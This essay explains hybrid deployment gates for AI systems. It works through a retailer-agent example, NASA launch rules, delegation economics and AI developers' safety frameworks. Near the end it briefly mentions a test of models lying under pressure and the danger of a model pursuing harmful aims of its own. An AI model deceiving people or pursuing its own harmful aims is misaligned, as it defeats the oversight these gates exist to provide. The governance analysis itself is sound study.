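# Hybrid deployment gates: fixed no-go floors with judged go decisions

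## What a deployment gate decides, and the hybrid design

A deployment gate is a point at which someone must decide whether an AI system may be released more widely. Companies often release a system in steps, starting with a few users, one city or one kind of task, and then widening its reach after watching what happens. Each step that adds users, places, tasks or permissions is an expansion, and a gate comes before it. In a hybrid gate, an expansion is blocked if the system fails any of the criteria fixed in advance. If the system meets them all, the expansion still goes ahead only if people judge that it is justified.

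### Staged deployment

Engineers release ordinary software in much the same way. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of guidance for engineers who run large online services, describes "canarying", in which engineers use a new version for a small part of the traffic for a limited time, compare it with the old version, and then decide whether to continue. If a faulty version fails on 20% of the requests it handles, sending it only 5% of the traffic reduces the failures from 20% of all requests to 1%, and the engineers still learn of the fault. Testing before release cannot replace this step, because test environments differ from the real service and tests rarely cover everything that users do.

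Google released its Gemini 4 Argon model in stages in October 2026. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that trusted cybersecurity teams had it first, that paying developers and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan were next, and that Google was using the early group's feedback to refine its safeguards. On 13 October, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers. Google let the small early group use the model without its cyber guardrails, so a stage that limits who has access can still loosen what those users are allowed to do. Developers also don't always control the gate alone. In June 2026, OpenAI restricted the release of its GPT-5.6 Sol model at the Trump administration's request, as ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product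 to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

Physical systems are often deployed in steps that set where they can operate and what they are permitted to do. Waymo (2020) described entering a new area with human drivers first, then with automated driving and a trained operator on board who could take over, and removing the operator only after a separate decision that the vehicle was ready.

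Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, argues that a gate should decide on a use of AI at a proposed scope, which includes the system's authority, the human checking around it, any transaction limits, the volume, the environment and the people affected. For example, one system recommends refunds to a clerk, another pays each refund after a clerk approves it, and a third pays refunds by itself up to a cap. These are the same business idea at three scopes. A good record for the recommender is poor evidence about the system that pays by itself, so a system that has passed once still needs a new decision at each step.

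Higher case volume alone can make a safeguard inadequate, and a small pilot may not reveal the problem. Srivastava describes a scenario with made-up figures in which a company's staff can review 600 cases a day and catch 85% of the unsafe actions in the cases they review. In a pilot of 300 cases a day, they can review every case. At 1,644 cases a day, they can review just over a third, so they stop about 31% of all unsafe actions, while the company's limit on losses would require about 75%.

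### Go, hold and rollback

A hypothetical retailer uses an AI agent to update customers' addresses, reset their passwords and replace their payment details. The agent handles 2,000 tasks a day, and the team that runs it proposes raising that to 20,000. The harm considered at the gate is an unauthorised account change, which is one that the account holder did not request and the retailer had no other right to make. The retailer has set one criterion in advance. The team must show with 95% confidence that the rate of unauthorised changes is below 5 per 10,000 tasks. At exactly 5 per 10,000, the agent would make one unauthorised change a day at its present volume and ten a day after the expansion.

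Requiring 95% confidence makes the criterion considerably stricter than the limit of 5 per 10,000 suggests. An agent whose true rate is 5 per 10,000 would have less than a one in twenty chance of passing by luck. Suppose auditors check two weeks of work, or 28,000 tasks, and find every unauthorised change. An agent right at the limit would make 14 on average, but an agent passes only if it made seven or fewer. An agent that made eight would fail, even though its observed rate is only 2.9 per 10,000.

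It is also uncertain whether evidence from 2,000 tasks a day is enough to justify expanding to 20,000. Srivastava's prototype rules let a company apply evidence to at most six times the volume at which it was gathered, and only if the assumption that it still applies is stated and evaluated. Under that rule, the retailer's two weeks of evidence could support an expansion to 12,000 tasks a day. The factor of six is a policy choice that Srivastava says still needs field testing, but a tenfold increase is large enough that the evidence might not carry over.

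The decision at the gate is either go or hold. A go lets the expansion proceed. A hold keeps the agent at 2,000 tasks a day until the team has fixed something or gathered more evidence. A rollback can come only after a go, if something the retailer sees during the expansion leads it to return the agent to its earlier volume, permissions or version. In Stage-Gate, a method for taking new products from idea to launch, managers at each gate choose between go, kill, hold and recycle. Their criteria include market attractiveness and financial reward, whereas a deployment gate decides whether the expansion is safe. Whether it would be profitable also matters, but Srivastava keeps that question separate so that no expected profit can make up for a failed risk check.

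A gate can err by approving an unsafe expansion (a wrong go) or by stopping a safe one (a wrong hold). The retailer cannot directly check whether it has made either error, because it observes only a sample, not the agent's true rate. If the true rate is 3 per 10,000, the agent is safe by the retailer's own standard, yet it would fail the two-week test about six times in ten, and each failure would lead to a wrong hold. Moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely. Google warns of the same problem in canarying, where engineers will reject good releases if their idea of acceptable behaviour is too strict and miss bad ones if it is too loose.

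The two errors also cause different harms. After a wrong hold, customers wait longer for human staff, who also make mistakes. After a wrong go, strangers may get into customers' accounts, and a rollback prevents further break-ins but does not return what a thief has already taken.

### Fixed criteria and discretion

Write $F$ for the statement that the system has met every criterion on a list drawn up in advance, and $J$ for the statement that the people at the gate, having weighed all the evidence, judge the expansion to be justified. Two pure designs are then possible. Under fixed criteria,

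$$\text{go} = F,$$

and under discretion,

$$\text{go} = J.$$

*AgentAssay* (2026), which presents a method for testing AI agents, comes close to the design with fixed criteria. It defines a deployment gate as a function with three outputs. The agent deploys without human approval if it passes its test suite and the tests cover enough of its behaviour. A failed suite blocks deployment. A person reviews the case if the results are inconclusive or the coverage is too low.

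Fixed criteria typically fail because they omit a harm. The retailer's agent might make almost no unauthorised changes but read out order histories to anyone who asks, and a gate that checks only for unauthorised changes would approve it. Teams also learn to work towards the listed criteria, so a pass gradually becomes weaker evidence about everything else.

The problem with leaving the decision to discretion is that there is no set standard. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns in its guidance on AI agents that checkpoints without stated criteria produce inconsistent decisions. Because every decision starts afresh, people who want the expansion also get a new chance to explain away each bad number, often with a launch date already set.

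Fixed floors and judged decisions differ largely in when people do the hard thinking. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) draws a similar contrast for the regulation of frontier AI, the most capable general models. With rules, policymakers decide what companies must do while drafting the text, which leaves regulators little discretion. With principles, companies work out what the text requires when they act, and regulators have much more discretion in checking them. A list fixed in advance has the advantage that its writers don't yet know the result. People who judge afterwards know far more about the system, but they also know how much people want it to pass.

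*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) mostly favours judgement. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. The paper prefers this approach to precise rules because frontier AI changes quickly and nobody understands it well. But it adds that regulators may want specific rules for better-understood risks, or may want to require particular safeguards. A gate that combines rules with judgement is a small extension of this position.

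### The hybrid gate

In a hybrid gate the expansion needs both conditions:

$$\text{go} = F \wedge J.$$

If the system misses any criterion in $F$, the decision is a hold, without discussion. If it meets them all, people discuss whether to deploy it. In *AgentAssay*, a person steps in when the tests are inconclusive, but here people must also step in when the system passes, because a list of criteria can expose dangers its writers foresaw but cannot rule out others.

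The formula implies that a hybrid gate approves nothing that either pure design, with the same list and the same people, would have refused. It therefore produces no more wrong goes than either one, and no fewer wrong holds. This assumes that people judge the same way with the list as without it, but someone who knows that the agent has already passed a hard test may read the rest of the file less carefully, which would change $J$.

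The criteria in $F$ are called floors. They are fixed in advance, and if the system fails to meet any of them, the expansion stops. The people deciding at the gate cannot set them aside. The retailer's limit on unauthorised changes is a floor. Any other measure that counts in the decision is an indicator, and the people at the gate may decide against it. For example, the retailer might track customer complaints as an indicator. If complaints jump during a postal strike, the people at the gate may conclude that the agent did not cause the jump and approve the expansion anyway. A decision that goes against an indicator is an override. A judged go is an approval that people give only after the system has met every floor, based on their assessment of all the evidence.

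Floors can have exceptions too, called waivers, but only someone above the people at the gate can grant them. If the head of operations runs the retailer's gate, that might be the chief executive. Overrides and waivers both require a written rationale, a record of the reasons signed by a named person before the decision takes effect. The signature has to come first because it is easy to find good reasons for a decision that has already turned out well.

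Independent sign-off is consent from someone who does not answer to those who want the expansion, such as a fraud team that reports to the retailer's finance director. A rollback trigger is a signal, fixed in advance, that pauses or reverses the expansion. It is meant for problems that get past the floors, the judges and the independent signatory. Finally, a hybrid gate needs rules about who may change a floor and when, because a floor that can be edited by the team that wants the expansion is really an indicator.

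### Slide

Slide is the gradual weakening of a gate through waivers, reinterpretation or moved thresholds, with no open decision to weaken it. It can happen while the gate's paperwork stays in order, and overwork may be enough to start it, even without bad faith. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what companies' AI agents may do, warns that if too many low-risk cases go to human reviewers, teams may bypass the gate or "approve mechanically". AWS likewise says that requiring human sign-off for every change encourages people to go around the process, and Google notes that operators may disable or ignore a canary check that raises too many false alarms. These are practitioners' warnings rather than measurements, but they suggest that a gate that produces many wrong holds may end up producing wrong goes, because people stop taking it seriously.

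Waivers can become routine even if each one is reasonable when the chief executive signs it. Suppose the retailer's agent misses its floor in November and the chief executive grants a waiver for the holiday season. In February another team asks for one and cites the November waiver. A year later, teams set aside a week in their project plans to obtain the waiver and no time to fix the agent.

The meaning of a criterion can also change while its wording stays the same. Someone at the retailer might decide that a change which staff reverse within an hour does not count as unauthorised. Or the agent might start answering questions about opening hours, with each answer counted as a task. If those questions come to make up half of its tasks, the measured rate halves, even though the agent makes as many unauthorised changes as before. This is hard to spot from outside because the written floor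 is still "below 5 per 10,000".

Moved thresholds change the standard itself, perhaps from 5 per 10,000 to 6 just after a result of 5.5. The standard can also change while the headline number stays the same. If the retailer lowers the confidence it requires from 95% to 90%, the agent with eight unauthorised changes in 28,000 tasks passes. Changing a threshold is not slide when new evidence shows that the floor was too strict and people with the authority to change it do so openly and for stated reasons.

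## Why fixed criteria may block but not approve

### The rule and the weighted score

Suppose the retailer adds a second floor. Its agent must keep unauthorised account changes below 5 per 10,000 tasks, as before, and must also reveal order histories to strangers in fewer than 5 of every 10,000. Write $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two rates, each at its 95% upper confidence limit, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for the limits the retailer has set. With any further floors added in the same way, the rule for a hybrid gate is

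$$\text{go} = (x_1 < c_1) \wedge (x_2 < c_2) \wedge \dots \wedge (x_n < c_n) \wedge J,$$

where $J$ is again the judges' approval.

A weighted score uses the same measurements in another way:

$$\text{go if } w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n < T.$$

With two weights of one half and a threshold $T$ of 5, an agent with figures of 8 and 1 scores 4.5 and passes, although it misses the floor on unauthorised changes by a wide margin. Its good result on order histories offsets the bad one. A team that knows this will improve whatever is easiest to improve. Floors prevent this offsetting. Waymo, which chose not to rank its release criteria, also avoids fixed weights.

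Some trade-offs are reasonable, though. In *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Myers and Saigol (2020) allow a car to follow too closely for a moment to avoid a crash. They grade such lapses by severity and add them up over many simulated tests. But if the car causes a collision while everyone else on the road behaves reasonably, the whole system fails and the testers need not look at the rest. They add that a car that breaks none of these absolute rules has not yet been shown to drive acceptably.

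### Two older systems with the same shape

American launch officials have worked for decades with a list of weather rules that can block a launch but cannot approve one. NASA's *Space Shuttle Weather Launch Commit Criteria* (2008) consists mostly of "do not launch" limits on temperature, wind, rain, cloud and electric fields. The launch limits end with a "Good Sense Rule". If the weather officer sees a hazard that breaks none of the limits, the officer reports it, and the launch director "may hold at any time based on the instability of the weather". The list has no matching rule that lets the director launch when a limit is broken but the weather looks safe.

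The weather team also uses judgement to decide whether a limit has been met. Roeder and McNamara, in *A Survey Of The Lightning Launch Commit Criteria*, describe a team of up to eight people who must all agree, on clear and convincing evidence, that the weather breaks no lightning rule. If any member has any doubt, the team treats the rule as broken. The team's director must give final approval before a rule moves from "red" back to "green".

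NASA kept this arrangement for its Artemis Moon rocket. Its *Artemis I Weather Criteria* (2022) has the weather team report hazards not on the list to the launch director, who decides whether they endanger the flight. On the day of the Artemis II launch attempt in April 2026, Local 10's *NASA Artemis II* (2026) described the same division of roles.

Not every number on NASA's lists is a strict floor. Under the shuttle rules, crews could not begin fuelling if forecasters put the chance of lightning near the pad above 20%, but the launch director could make an exception if the safety director agreed. That limit was therefore closer to an indicator that the person running the gate could override with a second person's consent.

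British nuclear regulation has a similar asymmetry at its upper limit. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the yearly risk of death that a plant poses to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which typically means adding protection until the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a plant's risk is 1 in 50,000, a fifth of the upper limit, its operator must still fit a further safety system unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate.

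Below the lower British line of 1 in a million, by contrast, the duty as Koessler and colleagues describe it no longer applies, so meeting the number is almost enough to approve the plant. That is reasonable only where someone can estimate so small a risk credibly. The judged part of such a system has drawbacks too. Critics have called the duty in the middle band vague and blamed it for harmful caution and stifled innovation.

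### The premises

The argument for letting fixed criteria block but not approve has three premises:

1. No list written in advance covers every way to fail.
2. People under pressure to launch err towards yes.
3. A wrong go usually costs more than a wrong hold, or is harder to undo.

If lists of criteria have gaps and the people judging a deployment lean towards yes, then neither meeting every criterion nor getting those people's approval can be enough on its own. Requiring both means wrongly holding back more deployments, which is worth accepting if a wrong approval is worse than a wrong hold.

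**Gaps in the list.** According to Roeder and McNamara, the only lightning rule for launches before 1969 was to avoid thunderstorm clouds. That year, lightning struck Apollo 12 twice during its ascent. A rocket and its hot exhaust conduct electricity and together can trigger a strike in an electric field a hundred times weaker than natural lightning needs. Officials wrote new rules for this danger, but in 1987 an unmanned Atlas/Centaur rocket triggered a strike that upset its guidance. The rocket turned sideways and began to break up, and safety officers destroyed it. A major revision of the rules followed in 1988.

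One objection is that the gap in 1969 was a lack of knowledge. If nobody understood triggered lightning, a judge would have missed it too. A judge helps with dangers that people can see on the day but didn't think to include in the criteria, and helps much less with dangers that nobody understands.

A well-chosen criterion can also cover hazards its writers did not foresee. One of the lightning rules limits the electric field at the ground, whatever its cause, and Roeder and McNamara explain that it is there partly to catch unrecognised hazards. The retailer could similarly limit all customer losses that follow contact with the agent, instead of listing the mistakes that might cause them. Such criteria narrow the gaps in a list. By the mid-2000s, no rocket launched under the modern rules had triggered a strike, which is a good record for a list, although the Good Sense Rule was also in force.

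Koessler and colleagues argue that companies have strong incentives to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that it is acceptable, and that a limit set in advance prevents this. They infer this from the incentives and have no count of decisions that went wrong this way. The direction of the bias also depends on who is judging. A reviewer who will be blamed for an accident but get no credit for an on-time launch may lean towards no.

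A fixed limit can also shift pressure onto the risk estimate, because people who cannot argue about what level of risk is acceptable have more reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues list this among the main arguments against risk thresholds. A floor is therefore only as resistant to pressure as the measurement behind it. The retailer's floor would be fairly resistant if outside auditors drew the sample of tasks, and much less so if the team that wants the expansion decided which changes count as unauthorised.

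**Unequal costs.** When Roeder and McNamara wrote, calling off a launch attempt cost from \$150,000 to more than \$1 million, depending on the rocket. The 1987 accident destroyed the rocket and, as Washington Examiner's *The space weather experts who give the go-ahead on when to launch* recounts, a Navy satellite that had taken years to build. If a wrong hold costs $C$ and a wrong go costs $L$, holding is the cheaper choice whenever the chance that the expansion is unsafe, $p$, satisfies

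$$pL > (1-p)C.$$

For a loss a hundred times the cost of a delay, that means holding at any chance above about 1%.

Delay can also do harm, sometimes of the same kind as a wrong go. Suppose the retailer's clerks make 8 unauthorised changes per 10,000 tasks and its agent really makes 3. The proposed expansion would move 18,000 tasks a day from clerks to the agent, so each day of a wrong hold leads to nine unauthorised changes that the agent would have avoided. Customers cannot undo these any more easily than the changes that follow a wrong go. The premise that a wrong go does more harm than a wrong hold is therefore weak when the new system replaces something more dangerous. It is much stronger when the system could cause a new kind of harm or a far larger one. A company should check the premise for each expansion and include the comparison with present practice in the file that the judges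 read.

### The arithmetic of two conditions

In a hypothetical set of 100 proposed expansions, 20 are unsafe. The floors stop 70% of the unsafe expansions and 10% of the safe ones. A sound judge approves 30% of the unsafe expansions and 90% of the safe ones. Used alone, either the floors or the judge would let through 6 unsafe expansions and stop 8 safe ones.

If the two make their errors independently, the unsafe expansions that get past both number

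$$20 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 = 1.8,$$

and the safe ones that at least one of them stops number

$$80 \times (1 - 0.9 \times 0.9) = 15.2.$$

Now let pressure on the judge raise the approval rate for unsafe expansions to 90%, and leave everything else as it was.

| Gate | Wrong goes | Wrong holds | Unsafe share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floors alone | 6 | 8 | 7.7% |
| Sound judge alone | 6 | 8 | 7.7% |
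| Floors and sound judge | 1.8 | 15.2 | 2.7% |
| Pressured judge alone | 18 | 8 | 20% |
| Floors and pressured judge | 5.4 | 15.2 | 7.7% |

Floors are most valuable when the judgement is poor. Adding them to a sound judge prevents 4.2 wrong goes and causes 7.2 more wrong holds, which is worthwhile if a wrong go is more than about 1.7 times as harmful as a wrong hold. With a pressured judge, the same floors prevent 12.6 wrong goes for the same 7.2 wrong holds, which is worthwhile even if a wrong go is only 0.6 times as harmful.

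The pressured judge approves 90% of expansions, whether safe or unsafe, so an approval is no evidence of safety. When this judge decides alone, 20% of approved expansions are unsafe, the same share as with no gate. When the judge reviews only expansions that pass the floors, the unsafe share is 7.7%, the same as with the floors alone, and the judge rejects 7.2 safe expansions more or less at random. A company that cannot protect its judges from pressure therefore gains very little by adding judged go decisions to the floors.

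It is optimistic to assume that the judges and the floors err independently. If the judges read the same test results that the floors use, both may pass the same six unsafe expansions. The company then has 6 wrong goes, as many as with either alone, and may still have most of the extra wrong holds. To bring wrong goes close to 1.8, the judges have to look at evidence that the floors leave out.

Passing the floors can also give the judge false confidence. In the extreme case, the judge approves everything that meets the floors, which brings the gate back to 6 wrong goes and 8 wrong holds. That is no worse than the sound judge alone, but only because these floors stop 70% of unsafe expansions. If they stopped 20%, a judge who trusted them completely would let through 16, compared with 6 for a sound judge with no floors, so trusting weak floors can be worse than having none.

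A badly placed floor can also block a launch with no gain in safety. On summer mornings at Cape Canaveral, instruments on the ground sometimes recorded electric fields above the launch limit with no significant cloud in the area. In 1996 this "sunrise effect" threatened to stop a shuttle launch, but it faded in time for the shuttle to leave on schedule. Experimenters sent up balloons later that summer and found that the field was too shallow to endanger a rocket, and officials relaxed the limit for such conditions.

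Wrong holds also accumulate as floors are added. A single floor that stops 10% of safe expansions is tolerable in most settings, but ten such floors with independent errors would stop $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, of them.

### What economists know about limits with freedom inside them

Economists have studied a similar problem, called delegation, since the 1970s. A principal has the authority to decide, but an agent (here a person) knows more and wants something slightly different. The principal cannot pay the agent to behave well and can only choose which decisions to permit. Holmström proved in 1977 that, under certain assumptions, the best choice is to permit an interval of decisions, so that the agent may do anything up to a limit and nothing beyond it (Ball and Gao, 2023, *Benefiting from Bias*).

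A small version shows why. Let $\theta$ be the size of expansion that the evidence supports, from 0 (none) to 1 (the largest possible), with every value equally likely. The judges know $\theta$ and the board does not. The judges always want a little more, $\theta + b$, where $b$ is their bias. The board's loss is the square of the difference between the size chosen and the size the evidence supports. Suppose the board sets a cap that begins to bind when $\theta$ reaches $\hat\theta$. The best cap equals the average of $\theta$ over all the cases in which it binds:

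$$\hat\theta + b = \frac{\hat\theta + 1}{2}, \quad\text{so}\quad \hat\theta = 1 - 2b \quad\text{and the cap is}\quad 1 - b.$$

With a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9 and the board's average loss is 0.0087, compared with 0.0100 if the judges are free and 0.083 if the board fixes the size itself at 0.5. The cap makes little difference here because judges with so small a bias are nearly always worth listening to. With a bias of 0.3, the cap falls to 0.7 and the loss is 0.054, which is still lower than the loss from ignoring the judges (0.083) or leaving them free (0.090). The cap should tighten as bias grows, and capped judges remain useful long after they have become too biased to be left free. Once the bias reaches one half, the board does best to decide for itself.

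In *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2005; published in *Econometrica* in 2006), Amador, Werning and Angeletos reached a similar result for a person who plans to save but will be tempted to spend. The person will learn later how urgent the spending is, so giving up all choice in advance would be a mistake. They found that the best plan always includes a minimum level of savings, which rises as the temptation grows. Their reasoning applies well to a gate. Some of the tempted person's demands are so large that no real need could justify them, so refusing them loses no information. The best minimum is somewhat stricter and also rules out a few demands that a real need might have justified.

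They also point out that if an outsider could observe and verify the need, the parties could write a rule about it and avoid the problem. This suggests that floors at a gate can cover facts outsiders can check, such as a rate in an audited sample, while judges should be free to use what they know but cannot prove to an outsider. A floor is a better tool than the cap in these models because it depends on something measured, while the cap applies regardless of the facts.

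The economists' result fails in several circumstances that a gate designer might well meet. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that the interval is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned, which leaves open what to do with a badly biased judge. Amador and colleagues' result requires that higher levels of need not become rare too quickly. If the tempted person values the future at half its proper weight, for example, a level of need 1% higher must be no more than about 3% less common. If the frequency falls faster than that, the planner can do better than a simple minimum by also forbidding some choices in the middle of the range.

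Deliberate waste can help as well. In *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov corrected two of the original paper's results by showing that the best plan may attach a purely wasteful burden to some choices, even for the person with the greatest need. Their earlier paper, *Delegation and Nonmonetary Incentives* (2009), gives the example of bureaucratic paperwork, which someone with a weak reason will not bother to complete.

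In Ball and Gao's own paper, the agent knows nothing at first and has to work to find out. Freedom to decide makes that work worthwhile, so an agent left with little to decide learns little. When the agent's bias is small, they find that the principal should keep a cap but also remove the options around the one the agent would pick without any research. An agent who hasn't done the research then has no comfortable choice. At a gate, the comfortable choice is usually to approve a system just because it cleared the floors. Requiring judges to give further reasons for a go removes that choice, so they have to read the file.

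All of this assumes that the principal will keep to the limit. Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, studied principals who can only partly commit and found that giving the agent freedom below a threshold is still best when the agent's bias is small. Commitment also affects what people do before the decision. *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, a working paper on contracts that rule outcomes out without ruling any in, describes the choice between long and short lists of permitted outcomes. A long list keeps more options open, but a short one can be better when the parties need a reason to invest beforehand, even though it will sometimes exclude the outcome they would have preferred. Similarly, a team that cannot argue its way past a floor has more reason to fix its agent before the meeting.

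### Should a threshold ever decide?

Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds, meaning limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, should inform decisions about frontier AI but not determine them, which seems to count against fixed floors. Their main reason is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, the worst harms are rare, and experts don't understand well why AI systems fail. Relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might misuse them.

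Half of this objection does not apply to a hybrid gate. The paper opposes making a threshold the sole basis for going ahead, and a hybrid gate's floors cannot approve anything. But a floor can force a hold on its own, and the objection does apply there. A floor based on an unreliable estimate will stop safe expansions about as often as unsafe ones. If a floor stopped half of each, adding it to the sound judge would cut wrong goes from 6 to 3 and raise wrong holds from 8 to 44, which is twelve more wrong holds for each wrong go prevented. Few companies would keep such a floor for long, and they would be right to drop it.

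How strong the objection is therefore depends on what the floor measures. The retailer counts unauthorised changes in a sample of real tasks, and the test already accounts for the known uncertainty in that count. An estimate of how much a model raises the chance of a biological attack depends on expert opinion about events that have never happened. For such risks, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which extra safety measures become necessary. Evaluators can test a model's abilities with much less uncertainty than they can estimate the resulting harm. If a model can give useful help with a biological weapon, a floor could block its release to more users until specified safeguards are in place.

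They don't fully endorse even that, since they allow that capability thresholds may also only inform a decision. Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, and a limit on it can be too strict if, for example, the people who would misuse the model can't access it. This is a good reason to be careful about where to set a floor, but a weaker reason to let the people deciding on deployment ignore one, because the floor exists to constrain their reasoning.

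When an estimate is too uncertain to stop an expansion automatically, the paper proposes that crossing the threshold should still have a fixed consequence. The company could be required to have further tests run, perhaps by outsiders, or to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the decision. The paper also suggests that different assessors should each judge one step on the way to the harm, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it. No single assessor would then produce the final figure, which would make low estimates harder to manufacture.

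## Fixed no-go floors

### What to settle before the results

A fixed floor needs more than a threshold such as "below 5 unauthorised changes per 10,000 tasks", because a team that wants its expansion can still argue about what counts as a change, who should count and for how long. To prevent this, the retailer settles six things before it has any results.

| | The retailer's rule |
|---|---|
| Measure | Account changes that the holder did not request and the retailer had no other right to make, divided by the number of tasks that could change an account. Changes that staff later reverse still count. |
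| Threshold | 5 per 10,000 |
| Uncertainty | The 95% upper confidence limit must be below the threshold, not just the observed rate |
| Who measures | Auditors from outside the agent's team, who draw the sample themselves |
| Date | Signed on 1 September, for a test that begins on 1 October |
| Missing data | A task that the auditors cannot classify counts as an unauthorised change |

Under this wording, the team cannot exclude changes that staff reversed within an hour, or pad the total with questions about opening hours.

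Even a few missing records can hide every failure in a sample. An agent right at the limit would make about three unauthorised changes in a sample of 6,000 tasks. If a fault wipes the logs of 60 of those tasks, the auditors lose only 1% of the sample, but that 1% could include all of the unauthorised changes. Leaving such tasks out would reward the team for poor logging. Counting them all as failures would be harsh, since the agent probably did nothing wrong in most of them. The retailer might therefore let the auditors clear a task by asking the account holder.

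OpenAI has applied a similar rule to its models. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules on the most capable models, reports that OpenAI has treated models as past a capability threshold without direct evidence that they were, because it could not rule out that they had crossed it.

The date guards against thresholds that move or disappear after the results are in. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its safety framework. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which scored above those thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports this sequence. The sequence doesn't prove that xAI dropped the thresholds because of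 the results, but a dated and binding threshold would have forced the company to address the results openly.

AI developers and their critics have adopted or proposed four kinds of floors: limits on how often something harmful happens, safeguards required once a model reaches a given capability, tests the developer must complete, and minimum waiting times.

### How much evidence a harm rate needs

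The retailer's floor limits a harm rate. The quickest way to meet it is to check a run of tasks and find no unauthorised change at all. If the true rate were 5 per 10,000, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tasks would be $(1-0.0005)^n$. To have 95% confidence that the rate is lower, the retailer needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$(1 - 0.0005)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.9995} \approx 6{,}000.$$

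A longer test can allow a few unauthorised changes. Suppose it allows two. If an agent right at the limit would make $\lambda$ of them on average, its chance of making two or fewer is close to

$$e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right).$$

This falls to 5% when $\lambda$ is about 6.3, and an agent at the limit makes 6.3 unauthorised changes in about 12,600 tasks.

The table compares these two tests with the two-week test of 28,000 tasks. The last three columns show how often an agent would pass, depending on its true rate.

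| Tasks checked | Days at 2,000 a day | Changes allowed | 1 per 10,000 | 3 per 10,000 | 5 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 3 | 0 | 55% | 17% | 5% |
| 12,600 | just over 6 | 2 | 87% | 27% | 5% |
| 28,000 | 14 | 7 | 99% | 40% | 3% |

All three tests are about equally good at stopping an agent whose true rate is right at the limit, but they differ in how often they fail good agents. The three-day test fails almost half of the agents whose true rate is a fifth of what the retailer allows, so a company that wants fewer wrong holds has to test for more days.

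The retailer must also fix the length of the test in advance. Suppose the team plans to run 6,000 tasks but asks to extend the test to 12,600, where more unauthorised changes are allowed, if it finds one or two. Either test on its own would pass an agent at the limit 5% of the time, but together they pass it about 8% of the time. Unlimited retries are worse. If the team can repeat the three-day test on fresh tasks whenever the agent fails, an agent at the limit has a better than even chance of passing within 14 attempts, or six weeks.

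These figures assume that the auditors catch every unauthorised change. If they catch only three in four, an agent at the limit passes the two-week test 18% of the time instead of 3%. The retailer can measure their detection rate by planting unauthorised changes in the sample and counting how many they find. The figures also assume that one unauthorised change doesn't make another more likely. But a thief who finds a phrase that fools the agent will use it again, so unauthorised changes may come in bursts. If they do, three days without one are weaker evidence than the formula implies.

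This method is impractical for rare harms. To show with the same confidence that some disaster happens less than once in a million tasks, the retailer would need about 3 million tasks without one, which would take four years at its present volume. This is one reason developers who worry about catastrophes base floors on what a model can do.

### Floors relative to the last release

A retailer that finds it hard to choose an absolute limit may be tempted to require only that each new version be about as safe as the one before. Suppose it allows the rate of unauthorised changes to worsen by up to 10% at each release. Ten releases that use the full allowance multiply the rate by

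$$1.1^{10} \approx 2.6.$$

An agent that started at 2 per 10,000 would end at 5.2, above the absolute limit, although every release met its floor.

The retailer also couldn't tell whether a release had stayed within the 10%. To distinguish a rate of 2.2 per 10,000 from one of 2.0, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need about 6.5 million tasks from each version. At 2,000 tasks a day, collecting that many would take almost nine years per version. With any realistic sample, the comparison would be mostly noise, so a team that blamed a bad result on chance would usually be right.

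Measuring every version against the same fixed baseline stops the drift. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's policy for handling capabilities that could cause severe harm, uses such baselines. It compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and its help with AI research to what OpenAI's own researchers could do in 2024. If OpenAI instead compared each model with the best one already on sale, small increases in capability could add up to a large one without any single increase looking dangerous.

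Some companies also allow themselves to judge their risk relative to that of competitors. Stelling and colleagues found such "marginal risk" clauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's clause, in its May 2025 framework, allowed it to consider lowering its required safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent ones, since Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. That reasoning may hold for one company on one occasion, but if several companies use it, each can cite the others to justify weaker safeguards, and the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone.

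A relative limit is still useful alongside an absolute one. If the retailer's agent goes from 1 unauthorised change per 10,000 tasks to 3, it may still be within the absolute limit, but something has gone wrong and the people deciding whether to deploy it should know.

### xAI's numeric limits

In August 2025, xAI set two numeric conditions for deployment. A model had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to lie, and it had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. The dishonesty limit is precise but lenient, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the test also has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", meaning the danger that a model pursues harmful aims of its own.

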